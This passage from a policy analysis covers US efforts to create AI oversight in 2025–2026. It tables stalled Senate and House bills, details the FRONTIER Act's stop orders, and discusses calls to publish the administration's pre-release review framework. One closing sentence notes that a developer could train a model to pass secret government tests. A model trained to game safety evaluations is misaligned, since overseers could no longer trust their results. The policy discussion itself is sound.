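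Companies lobby hardest when someone threatens to regulate them, so heavy spending can also be a sign that a company is losing. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the vote would have been closer if money had decided it. Senator Warner's office later called the proposed ban an attempt to do "Big AI's bidding".

The delay to the EU's rules on high-risk AI shows how hard it is to prove that industry pressure caused a change, as Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires. In July 2025 more than 40 heads of European companies signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a delay that November, and the rules for many high-risk systems will now start 16 months late. The companies clearly intended to delay the rules, but the technical standards they needed to comply were also behind schedule, so the Commission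 might have postponed the rules without the letter.

### Bills that would create a body or require reviews

| Proposal | Who would oversee | Main powers | Where it stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | a new independent body | licences and audits | its authors never turned the whole framework into law |
| Romney and four other senators, December 2024 | a review office in the Commerce Department | evaluation before release | Congress ended about two weeks later |
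| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S.2938), September 2025 | a programme in the Energy Department | compulsory testing, fines of at least $1 million a day | its sponsors were still asking for a vote a year later |
| Secure AI Development Act, July 2026 | a risk board in the standards institute, with tests by the National Security Agency | access 21 days before release, fines of at least $100,000 a day | introduced with no co-sponsors |
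| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | the commerce secretary and private auditors | audits and temporary stop orders | too little support for a vote before the election |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act, September 2026 | an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | binding standards, access 45 days before release | one senator's objection |

The 2023 framework by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, was the most ambitious. Companies would have needed a licence to develop the most capable general-purpose models or to use AI for risky purposes such as facial recognition. The new body could have audited them, and its staff would have faced strict conflict-of-interest rules. Opponents of licensing argued that it would protect large companies from new competitors and make it hard to publish open models.

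The senators' later bill replaced the independent body with tests run by an existing department. Hawley told Roll Call in September that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted a firmer process. A year of the later bill's minimum fines comes to $365 million, ten times the minimum under the Secure AI Development Act. The company in the earlier deterrence example, which gained $1 billion a year from a violation, could pay either amount and still profit. But both bills set only minimum fines, so the actual fines could be higher.

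*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, explains that the proposed review office would give developers a "take-home test" for dangerous abilities. The office would focus on chemical, biological, nuclear, radiological and cyber risks. A bill introduced two weeks before the end of a Congress has almost no chance of passing and mainly gives later sponsors a text to copy.

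Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require developers to hand a model's weights to the National Security Agency, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). His September bill with Brian Schatz would give that role to a civilian board instead. It would also require developers to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

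Warner asked the Senate to pass the September bill by unanimous consent on 29 September, the day of the White House accord. Any senator can stop a bill under this procedure by objecting, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, did. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against hasty legislation during a race with China.

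The point about judges is reasonable, since a wrong stop order can be very expensive, but a bill could address it by adding a right of appeal. In reply to those who would rely on the companies, Schatz said that firms preparing for record share sales could not be trusted to put safety ahead of their share price.

Cruz's objection blocked a shortcut but did not defeat the bill, which had no number yet and had not been debated in committee. Senators often request such shortcuts knowing that someone will object, because this forces an opponent to do so publicly. Most bills taking the ordinary route need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and this one would probably have gone through the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. Warner said he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

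Cruz was working on a different bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune. The senators considered letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). Their draft would also let the government block unsafe models, but it would override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of these talks. By the end of September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

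The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan in the House, has the most carefully designed stop order. Representative Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) sets out the steps:

- The commerce secretary makes a preliminary finding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and can suspend its development, release or internal use for 45 days.
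- A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after a fresh one.
- The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

This would have improved on the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which gave no detailed explanation. It also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's rules may not. But the president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will, so an order from the secretary would be least reliable when the White House favoured the developer.

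ARI objects that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the private auditors it relies on would take years to establish themselves. It also objects that developers could decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model outweigh the dangers. The secretary could intervene only after finding that a catastrophe was imminent. By contrast, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" in a related draft from June.

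State laws are the main obstacle to a compromise. Many Republicans will accept federal rules only if they replace state laws, which many Democrats will give up only in exchange for strong federal rules. A coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate in September asking for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and the right of states to set stricter rules (ARI, 2026). A bill that met all three demands would lose the support of most Republicans who want a single national standard.

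Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and are preparing AI legislation, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). They will be able to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and choose which bills come to a vote, but they will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate or override a veto. Creating an AI oversight body through a spending or defence bill that the president wants to sign might be easier than passing a separate bill.

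### The request to publish the review framework

While these bills stalled, the administration set up its own reviews. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for a voluntary framework under which the government examines frontier models before their release. The administration kept the framework confidential. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators asked it to explain its "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

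Twenty-eight organisations wrote to President Trump on 9 September, asking him to publish the framework. The signatories of the letter, which is on ARI's website, include the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some passages for security reasons, but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They also warned that showing the framework only to the largest developers could disadvantage smaller ones and lead to regulatory capture.

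The government has a good reason to hide the details of its tests, because a developer could train a model to pass them. That does not justify hiding who decides, how long a review takes or whether a company can appeal. The companies under review would need to know these things anyway, so keeping them confidential mainly hides them from the public, smaller developers and the legislators trying to write the same process into law.
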